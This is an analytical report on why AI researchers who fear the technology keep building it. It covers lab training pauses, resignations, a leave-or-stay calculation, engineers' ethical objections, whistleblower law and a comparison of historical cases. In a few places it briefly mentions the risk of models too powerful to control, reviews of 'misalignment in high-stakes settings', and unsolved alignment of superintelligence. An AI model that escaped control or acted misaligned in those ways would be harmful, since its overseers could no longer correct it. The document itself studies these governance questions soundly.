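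Staff may still have had some influence. Pachocki both signed the statement and helped lead the research that OpenAI paused. OpenAI described its two-week pause as "pacing", which was the signers' word. Anthropic mentioned the statement in its account of the pauses, but only when discussing coordination across the industry. It attributed its own decisions to the incidents and to older worries about training.

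The pauses had downsides for the companies. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, although that covers only part of the company's computing. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought that investors in a listed company might have reacted badly to a pause. But investors would also have disliked another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, so caution may have served the companies' commercial interests too.

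None of the pauses stopped all development. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work, and it began releasing Astra in early September, about a month after delaying it, according to Fortune (2026). The pause that September was its second in three months, and the company said it expected to need more pauses.

Anthropic's case also suggests that a written promise to pause matters less than one might hope. The company had committed to stop training if a model became too powerful for it to control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead. Six months later, it paused some training anyway. However, pausing for a few weeks to repair test systems does little to put a company behind its competitors,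 and the old commitment might have required a much longer pause.

### Two accounts of worker power

Belfield reviewed AI activism from 2013 to 2019 and concluded that it had succeeded mainly because AI specialists were scarce, which made them hard to replace, and shared a culture, which let them act together. He also thought it helped that companies such as Google sell to the public and are therefore sensitive to bad publicity. He left open whether these advantages would last, naming the supply of specialists and their unity as the main uncertainties.

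Some protests besides the one over Project Maven also had results. In 2018, fifty researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project, and the university soon stated that it would not do such work. That November, 20,000 Google workers and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, which helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff. Letters against contracts with US immigration agencies had no clear success.

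Later events fit the argument about scarcity fairly well. Google and Microsoft each cut thousands of jobs between 2023 and 2025, and both fired protesters, most of whom were not top AI researchers. Top researchers stayed scarce enough for Meta to offer some of them more than $100 million in 2025, and when people like them signed the pacing statement, their employers endorsed it. But these researchers have not tested their bargaining power by collectively demanding something that a frontier lab was determined to refuse.

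Belfield's other model has done worse. He treated employees, managers and the government as each having a veto over American military AI, so widespread work on weapons would need all three to agree. In practice, the government could find another company, as it did when Google left Maven, and managers who had conceded a point could later change their minds. Google's employees could veto only their own company's involvement, and only for a few years. In the Anthropic dispute, the government also punished a company for withholding its agreement, which a model of three independent vetoes does not allow for.

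In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan divide the handling of a harm into three steps: identifying it, deciding whether it needs action, and the organization's response. Workers who want a say in this process can argue that the system affects them personally, that they should control what their labour produces, or that they know the system better than anyone else.

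The Maven signers relied mostly on the second argument, since they objected to what Google was doing with their work. Microsoft's campaigners made a similar case, but they needed journalists to identify the harm, because neither they nor, by its own account, the company could see what Unit 8200 was storing. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had the strongest claim to special knowledge, because they were building the systems they were worried about.

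This account also helps explain why the gains were fragile. Workers at Google and Microsoft won a response to a particular harm but no lasting right to take part in the decision. Google's principles were company policy, so managers could rewrite them. The signers of the pacing statement asked the government to take on part of that decision, which would be harder for a company to reverse. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, another AI company, commented alongside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved.

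## Why do people who fear a technology keep building it?

Many AI researchers who want the industry to slow down still work in it, including most of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They usually argue that others would build the technology anyway, that careful builders will build it more safely, and that insiders have influence that critics lack. These arguments may well be right for some safety researchers. They are weaker for people whose work makes models more powerful, and insincere people can use them as easily as sincere ones.

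### Two who agreed and stayed

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two senior colleagues publicly backed much of his warning. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He wrote that staff really do believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10% within ten years, Nolan reports. In a passage quoted by the writer Cal Newport, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from existing models low, according to GDN Online, so his fear was about models that Anthropic and other companies had yet to build.

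Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible competitors. He also said that nobody can yet reliably align these systems, and that the plan, if there is one, is for each generation of AI to align the next better than people can align the current one. He stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

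Neither man expressed remorse. Hubinger has called Anthropic "very good", while reminding readers that he works there. But he does use voice. His job has included looking for Anthropic's mistakes, and in *evhub's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, he asked readers what the company should do differently. He adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) from a document for colleagues.

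Newport found such replies more shocking than Coxon's resignation. That reaction is understandable, but Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, and their leaving would not obviously reduce the danger they describe.

### The case for staying

Anthropic was founded on a version of this argument. Huamani (2026) recounts in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Dario Amodei, a former head of research at OpenAI, led a group that left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. The founders thought they could study the safety of the most powerful models only by building them, and they needed customers and investors to pay for that. They also hoped competitors would have to copy their safety practices.

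The argument for building a technology one fears depends on the technology coming anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". If he is right, a worried researcher can affect only who builds powerful AI and how.

Access is another reason to stay. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of large models, chose Anthropic over a university post and a new security nonprofit for which he had several potential funders. He did so mainly because he thought he could have the most near-term impact at a company that trains such models.

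In March 2023, Elon Musk and more than 1,100 others signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Less than six months later, he launched xAI (Fortune, 2023). He had been working on it and hiring from competitors around the time he signed, according to Business Insider, which cites *The New Yorker*. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, criticized Musk for launching xAI after signing the letter, though Hoffman had an AI start-up of his own (Fortune, 2023).

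Musk's decisions to sign the pause letter and to start xAI are more compatible than they look, because a person can want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. But the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and xAI had nothing close to that. Even its first model, released that November, was weaker. A pause would have held back Musk's competitors while he caught up, so his signature is very little evidence that he was willing to give anything up.

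### The argument as a calculation

Whether leaving does any good depends on roughly four quantities:

Effect of leaving = (own harm − replacement's harm) + signal − influence

"Own harm" is the harm a person's work would do over some period, and "replacement's harm" is what the next person in the job would do. "Signal" is the harm a public resignation would prevent, for instance by prompting regulation. "Influence" is the harm the person would have prevented by staying and changing decisions from inside. If the total is positive, leaving reduces harm.

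| Invented figures | Own harm | Replacement's harm | Signal | Influence | Effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who makes models more capable | 100 | 90 | 5 | 20 | −5 |
| The same, but harder to replace | 100 | 80 | 5 | 20 | +5 |
| The same, but with a stronger signal | 100 | 90 | 15 | 20 | +5 |
| The same, but with less influence | 100 | 90 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Safety researcher | −30 | −20 | 5 | 20 | −25 |

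On the first set of figures, the capabilities researcher should stay, but by a narrow margin. The answer would reverse if the signal more than doubled or the influence fell by more than a quarter. It would also reverse if the replacement's harm fell by only about 6%, from 90 to just under 85. A small error about replaceability can change the conclusion because the calculation subtracts one large number from another.

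The safety researcher's work prevents harm, so her figures are negative. If she leaves, whatever she does better than her replacement is lost, and even a fairly strong signal would not make up for it. The same reasoning could therefore have favored leaving for Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, and staying for Marks. It could still mislead a safety researcher if her main effect is to reassure customers and regulators about a product they should worry about.

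Some philosophers object to deciding the matter this way. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist called George who opposes chemical weapons. An older colleague offers George a job researching them and warns that the next candidate would do it with more zeal. Judged by consequences alone, George should accept. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility people have for their own actions. A researcher who agrees with him might resign even if resigning changed nothing.

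### How replaceable is a senior researcher?

The companies' spending suggests that top researchers are hard to replace. Meta's nine-figure offers would make little sense if the next candidate were nearly as good, though Meta may have been paying partly for speed or to keep people away from competitors. AI is also taking over part of the work. By May 2026, it was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. This probably makes most engineers easier to replace, but it may make the few people who choose what to try more valuable.

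A company may also not replace safety researchers who leave, as with OpenAI's Superalignment team. If Anthropic did not replace the safety researcher in the table, the effect of her leaving would fall from −25 to −45. That strengthens the case for staying, but a company so willing to drop her work probably gives her little influence.

### Have insiders changed decisions?

Insiders have often failed to change the decisions that mattered most, as Oppenheimer did over the hydrogen bomb and Tristan Harris did at Google.

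Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a better example. In April 2026 it announced the model, which could find thousands of unknown security holes in software, and gave it to around forty companies instead of releasing it publicly. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, credits the company's policy team with that decision. On the day of the announcement, an unauthorized group got into the model through a contractor's access.

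Most influence is harder to check. An insider who talks colleagues out of a bad idea usually leaves no public record, so it is hard to distinguish him from one who only imagines that he has influence. One reader who replied to Hubinger on LessWrong praised his team's research but doubted that it would challenge the core beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. Researchers may have a lot of influence over how a company builds a model but almost none over whether it builds one. If so, people who stay should count only their influence over how models are built.

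### Does a careful competitor slow the race?

Anthropic's founders can point to one clear success. In 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks and says such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

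Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, but the race did not slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which supports the claim that others would have gone ahead. However, Anthropic entered the market in 2023 and now makes some of the most capable public models, giving its competitors one more reason to hurry.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, thinks the company's participation brings catastrophe closer and makes it more likely. He accepts that some employees do very useful safety work. He objects mainly to the dozens who, he says, make Anthropic's models more capable but would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

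Anthropic has probably both improved safety practices and sped up development, and nobody has a good way of comparing the two effects. If its founders had never started it, some might have stayed at OpenAI and improved its models, and others might have argued for regulation from outside. The company will now have more money to compete with, because its stock market listing on November 19, 2026 raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The day before the listing, critics published a statement about the risks the company was taking, which now has over 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

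### An argument every competitor can use

Another reader who replied to Hubinger pointed out that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all worried that somebody else would build human-level AI first. More recently, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind each suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Each company is one of the competitors that the others expect to build it anyway. Three companies may all keep building because each believes it is the most careful, though at least two of them must be wrong.

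The argument can still be true for one company, even if others misuse it. If even one reckless competitor would keep building, a careful company that quits may only give up its place. A safety researcher at the most careful company may in fact be reducing the risk, as she believes she is.

But the reply works only if competitors would carry on, which is less certain than it sounds. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If the leaders of several companies would each stop if the others did, they have a coordination problem, and treating the race as inevitable makes it harder to solve.

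When a researcher argues that "our rivals are worse", outsiders learn little about whether the researcher is sincere, since an insincere person would say the same thing. The researcher may not know either. The argument is also a standard form of moral disengagement, and someone with valuable shares, a high salary and admired colleagues has strong reasons to find it convincing.

### Telling a strategy from a rationalization

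The best evidence that a strategy is sincere is a limit that people declare in advance and then keep when doing so requires sacrifice. Rotblat's condition for working on the bomb was a private version of this.

Anthropic's 2023 framework looked like a limit of this kind. The company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Williams and Freund, the original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", while the second, in 2024, also let it do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent protections. In February 2026 the company dropped the pause commitment, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

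A limit that loosens as the company approaches it is roughly what we would expect if the company were rationalizing. But Anthropic has a decent defence. It argued that the old rule discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could force it to stop. It also kept its existing protections and began publishing regular risk reports. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

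The change also shows that a company's promise can weaken when its staff change. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic still cited the policy in its defence, saying it sets out when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

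Anthropic kept its limits on military use when the Pentagon punished it for them. That is good evidence that its leaders will give up money for a principle, but the limits covered how customers use its models, not how fast it builds them.

A company that would stop if everyone else did should want laws that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's lobbying did not go as far as its own reasoning implied. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown or pause across countries. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked bill the company had drafted was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

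Outside checks help only if the company cannot control them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The review covers part of the August risk report. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could veto or redact the review, but did neither. They expect different terms in future.

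Under the new policy, Anthropic will adopt some stronger protections only if its competitors do or if it is clearly ahead of them. A clear lead would be a more severe test, because Anthropic could no longer blame its competitors if it kept racing.

Individuals can also set their own limits, which a new manager cannot revise. Carlini thought any commitment to Anthropic beyond a year was unrealistic, which at least gave him a date for reconsidering. In his thread, Marks gives his reason for staying but does not say what would make him leave.

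## What organizational conditions turned unease into action?

Technologists who have doubts about their work can often get a small fault fixed, but getting an employer to drop a product usually takes someone besides a troubled engineer, such as a nervous client or an official who controls the funding.

### From a faulty crane to a whole industry

In the summer of 2022, Widder and colleagues asked software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Because people with concerns chose to take part, the study cannot show how common any particular reaction is, which the surveys of British and American workers were meant to measure. It is more useful for tracing what happened after someone became worried. Most of the interviewees were contractors or worked for firms unknown to the public, and only one worked at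 a big technology company at the time.

Their concerns fell into four scopes, depending on how much of the employer's business they called into question.

| Scope | One engineer's concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A safety simulation for construction cranes gave wrong results | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| A feature | Rounding off map coordinates could deny people flood insurance | The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit |
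| A whole product | A model would find customers likely to take on debts they couldn't sustain | The engineer left, and thought the project would probably fail |
| The organization's purpose | The company made payday loans | He thought there was no point in raising it |

Wider concerns were harder to resolve because the employer would have had to give up more. The engineer working on crane simulations and his managers both wanted the simulations to be right. An engineer who objects to a feature, however, is opposing the manager or client who asked for it. The engineer at the payday lender imagined telling the founders to shut down or lose him, and expected them to reply, "Alright, leave, I guess."

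Even a narrow concern could go unaddressed if fixing it took time. One engineer objected to an app that tracked employees' locations on their personal phones. He suggested switching the tracking off whenever employees left the work site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the fix because it was too much work.

On this scale, Zoë Hitzig's objection to adverts in ChatGPT concerned a feature, while Jacob Coxon's objection to the race for superintelligence came close to questioning why frontier labs exist.

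### Refusing, stalling and leaving

Some of the engineers got their way by not mentioning ethics. One was worried about a project to identify people from photographs of their faces. He told his managers that the team was too short-staffed to do it, and steered them towards the easier task of checking whether two photographs show the same person.

Others refused without saying so, like the engineer who was asked for a way around spam filters and deliberately built one that worked badly. A few asked to move to another project, which was easier for senior people at firms with plenty of other work. One employer had a rule that nobody had to work on military software. An engineer who thought a rushed hospital update would endanger patients told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he wouldn't do it. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update.

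A count of resignations would leave out all of these people, as well as those who turned down a job offer or never applied, which many found easier than quitting.

Resignation was usually a last resort, and its effect depended on how much the project needed that person. One contractor heard that his client had cancelled the project after he left. He thought a departure makes a consulting firm look unable to manage its work. The engineer on the debt project had been the only one there with much software development skill. But a contractor who turned down work he objected to found that "the company hired someone else", and wished he had taken the contract and done it badly.

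These are the engineers' own accounts, and people may like to think that a project collapsed because they left. Still, it is plausible that one resignation can end a small, struggling project but have little effect on a large one. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said that some of his favourite employees had left over the company's contract with the US immigration agency, but Palantir kept the contract.

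### Money, visas and friendly bosses

Engineers who acted often had money or family support to rely on. One had life insurance money after his father's death and no longer needed the salary, and another's parents had promised to help keep him housed. Engineers with families to support said that needing an income made it harder to act. According to one interviewee, Indian engineers on the H-1B, a US work visa tied to a job, have so little time to find another employer that they take whatever job is available.

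Another engineer thought developers had a special duty to be difficult about ethics, because everyone he knew had found work quickly even after the 2008 financial crash. His argument was stronger in 2022 than after the layoffs that followed.

Some people feared for their careers as well as their jobs. A director told an engineer in the aid sector that their contract kept him from firing them, but that the sector was small and their career in it was pretty much over. The worry alone could be hard to bear. One man who quit several jobs over ethical concerns recalled vomiting in the car park before work.

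Hostile, hierarchical workplaces made people less willing to speak up, and trust in managers made them more willing. But some respondents said a friendly workplace had made it harder to speak up. One explained that "the boss was a friendly chap", and another mentioned the owners' attempts at bonding. A man who worked remotely found the distance from his manager helped him to object, because he cared less about the manager's opinion.

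Hirschman expected attachment to an organization to give people more time to object before they left. In these accounts, attachment sometimes kept them from objecting at all. This may matter at frontier labs, where many worried staff admire their colleagues and share their beliefs about the danger.

The employer's source of income mattered too. Consultants felt they had to please clients who might hire them again, while an engineer at a public university thought taxpayers' money left the team freer to work in the public interest. Charities were not always easier places to act on unease, because some answered to their donors more than to the people they served.

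Widder and colleagues also doubt Haydn Belfield's account of an AI community that acts together. None of their participants who worked on AI saw themselves as part of an organized group, and only two participants raised the idea of a union. One of the two had tried to organize colleagues alone. Belfield's account may fit well-known researchers at leading laboratories better than it fits most people who write software.

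### Those whose job was to object

Some companies employ people specifically to raise ethical problems. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom had done such work at technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample probably leaves out those under the tightest restrictions.

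Colleagues were mostly pleasant to these ethics workers and agreed with their aims, but few senior managers would delay a launch for them. Product managers controlled the time and money, and often consulted the ethics staff only when a product was nearly finished. The companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at one company had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by limiting it, and he never saw anyone prove this. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams. Each change broke up working relationships that the ethics staff relied on.

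One woman rarely used the words "ethics" or "fairness". She told product teams she was there to help them make a better product.

These workers had no authority to stop anything and carried the risk themselves. A man the researchers call Dave started his company's AI ethics work, but left because he expected to be the one who would find a serious problem and have to blow the whistle without protection. Several interviewees said the pressure was worse for women and people of colour, who were often the most committed to the work.

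A few companies had a formal process that required product teams to assess a product's likely effects at the start and a committee to review anything sensitive. Most interviewees who had seen this process liked it. It makes raising objections part of someone's job, so raising a concern depends less on one employee's courage. Ali and colleagues did not test whether such reviews stopped more products.

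### Shares, silence and the right to warn

Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares that vest, or become theirs gradually, over several years. Employees who leave lose their unvested shares, as Coxon did at Anthropic and Brian Acton did at Facebook. This makes leaving expensive for any reason.

OpenAI's exit agreements went further, because departing employees who would not promise to stay quiet risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the promise was lifelong and that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to make it in 2024. The company backed down after press coverage. Silence among people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they had no worries.

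In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what the signers feared was legal. They asked companies to drop such agreements, to let employees report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

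Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove the real reason for their dismissal, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

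### What whistleblower law covers in late 2026

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, granted part of what the letter had asked for. The law (text on FindLaw) bans contracts that stop certain employees of frontier developers from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who files a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway. This gives a case like the OpenAI executive's a better chance, if the law covers the employee's report.

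SB 53 would not protect many reports. Any employee may report a violation of the law, including false statements by a large developer about catastrophic risks, but only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents may report a danger that breaks no law. That danger must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. It is unclear which employees count as responsible for these risks, and a narrow reading would include only safety staff. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have qualified. He also made his report on X, while the law protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company.

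Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the bill. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, one change removed contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test whether their models are dangerous. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is about ten minutes' revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a bigger deterrent.

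The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, former staff and family members. LawAI thinks covering family members matters because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The directive can also protect people who go to the press if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. From August 2026, it also covers violations of the EU's AI Act. However, it applies to breaches of EU law, so someone who fears a model that complies with every rule would have a weaker claim to protection.

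The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. The strongest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in May. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 groups endorsed the bill and that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures. In June 2026 two of the bill's sponsors offered a similar text, which also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

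There is no sign that Congress has passed either version, and whistleblowers have not been central to the debate since. In a September letter to Senate leaders about AI safety, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups said whistleblower protections deserved attention but did not include them in their minimum demands. In October three House members proposed protecting people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. In *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky tied the announcement to the release of a film about Frances Haugen.

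Another House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would set federal safety rules for frontier models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says states could adopt stronger protections but does not mention whistleblowers.

### Thirteen cases compared

Legal protection and savings make it easier for one person to act. Whether the work stops also depends on other conditions. The table lists these conditions for well-known cases in physics, biology, social media and AI. The labels are rough judgements, and less well-known cases might show a different pattern.

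| Case | Timing of unease | Who had to agree | Who paid, and did they want it? | Could others take over? | Cost of exit | Defined thing to stop? | Outside ally | Did the work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Japan, 1945 | Late | The president | Government, yes | Yes | High | Yes | None | No |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Early | The president | Government, yes | Mostly | Low | Yes | None | No |
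| Star Wars pledge, 1985 | Early | President and Congress | Government, mostly | Yes | Low for most | Yes | Some in Congress | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Early | One small field | Public agencies, unsure | Yes | Some delay | Yes | National Academy of Sciences | For seven months |
| Bird flu, 2012 | After first results | A few dozen researchers | Governments, unsure | Not easily | Some delay | Yes | Government advisers | For a year |
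| Edited babies, since 2015 | Early | Anyone with the skill | Few funders, mostly no | Yes | Low for most | Yes | Regulators | Mostly |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Early | A few laboratories | Science funders, increasingly no | Not easily | A distant goal | Yes | Funders and academies | So far |
| Social media confessions, 2017 | Late | Company leaders | Advertisers, yes | Yes | Low, as most had left | No | None with power | No |
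| Haugen and Béjar, 2021–26 | Late | Meta, under legal pressure | Advertisers, yes | Yes | High for Haugen | Yes, by 2026 | State attorneys general | Some features |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Early | Google's managers | Pentagon, yes | Yes | Low | Yes | None needed | At Google only |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Late | Microsoft's managers | Israeli military, yes | Yes | High for protesters | Yes | The Guardian | Some services |
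| OpenAI departures, 2024 | Early | Several companies | Investors, yes | Yes | High for some | No | None with power | No |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Early | Several companies and governments | Investors, yes | Yes | Unvested shares | Loosely | Some senators | No |

In the seven cases where at least some of the work stopped or changed, people could say exactly what they wanted to stop. The social media confessions and the 2024 departures from OpenAI lacked such a target, and Coxon had only a loose one. But a specific target was not enough by itself. The physicists who opposed bombing Japan, the hydrogen bomb and Star Wars had very clear targets and still lost.

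An outside ally was nearly as common, with six of the seven cases having one that could withhold money, change the rules or embarrass the company. Google's staff had none, but their own managers gave way over Project Maven. OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements also fits the pattern, because the dispute concerned one contract term at one company and press coverage was critical.

Coxon's case shows that allies may be of little help if they cannot get results. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites reports that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill, which its backers hoped to introduce within a week. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

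The number of people who had to agree mattered less than whether the worried people were among them. Truman alone decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and he did not share his advisers' doubts. Many more people had to agree to the pause in experiments before Asilomar, but they were biologists who controlled their own work, and the agencies that funded them had no pressing need for the results. Google and Microsoft had customers who wanted the work, but both companies could easily afford to lose the business.

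Early unease was present in four of the seven successes and four of the six failures, so it does not distinguish the two groups. It did affect how much people could win. The late objectors got changes to some features or services, while biologists stopped whole kinds of experiment before anyone depended on them.

Having little to lose by leaving is no better a guide, because most people had little to lose by refusing Star Wars missile-defense funding or criticizing Facebook after they left. When others could take over the work, it often moved to them, as it did after the protests at Google and Microsoft.

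The halt on creating gene-edited babies is a partial exception to nearly all of this, since it has mostly held although anyone with the skill could break it. Rotblat is a different kind of exception, because he left the Manhattan Project despite having almost no favourable conditions and facing a hostile security service.

The race among frontier labs lacks most of the conditions that recur in the successful cases. Several companies would have to stop, their investors want them to continue, and the people worried about the race have not agreed on exactly what should stop. The SAFE AI Act could change some of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft that would let the government block dangerous models and hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model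 almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.
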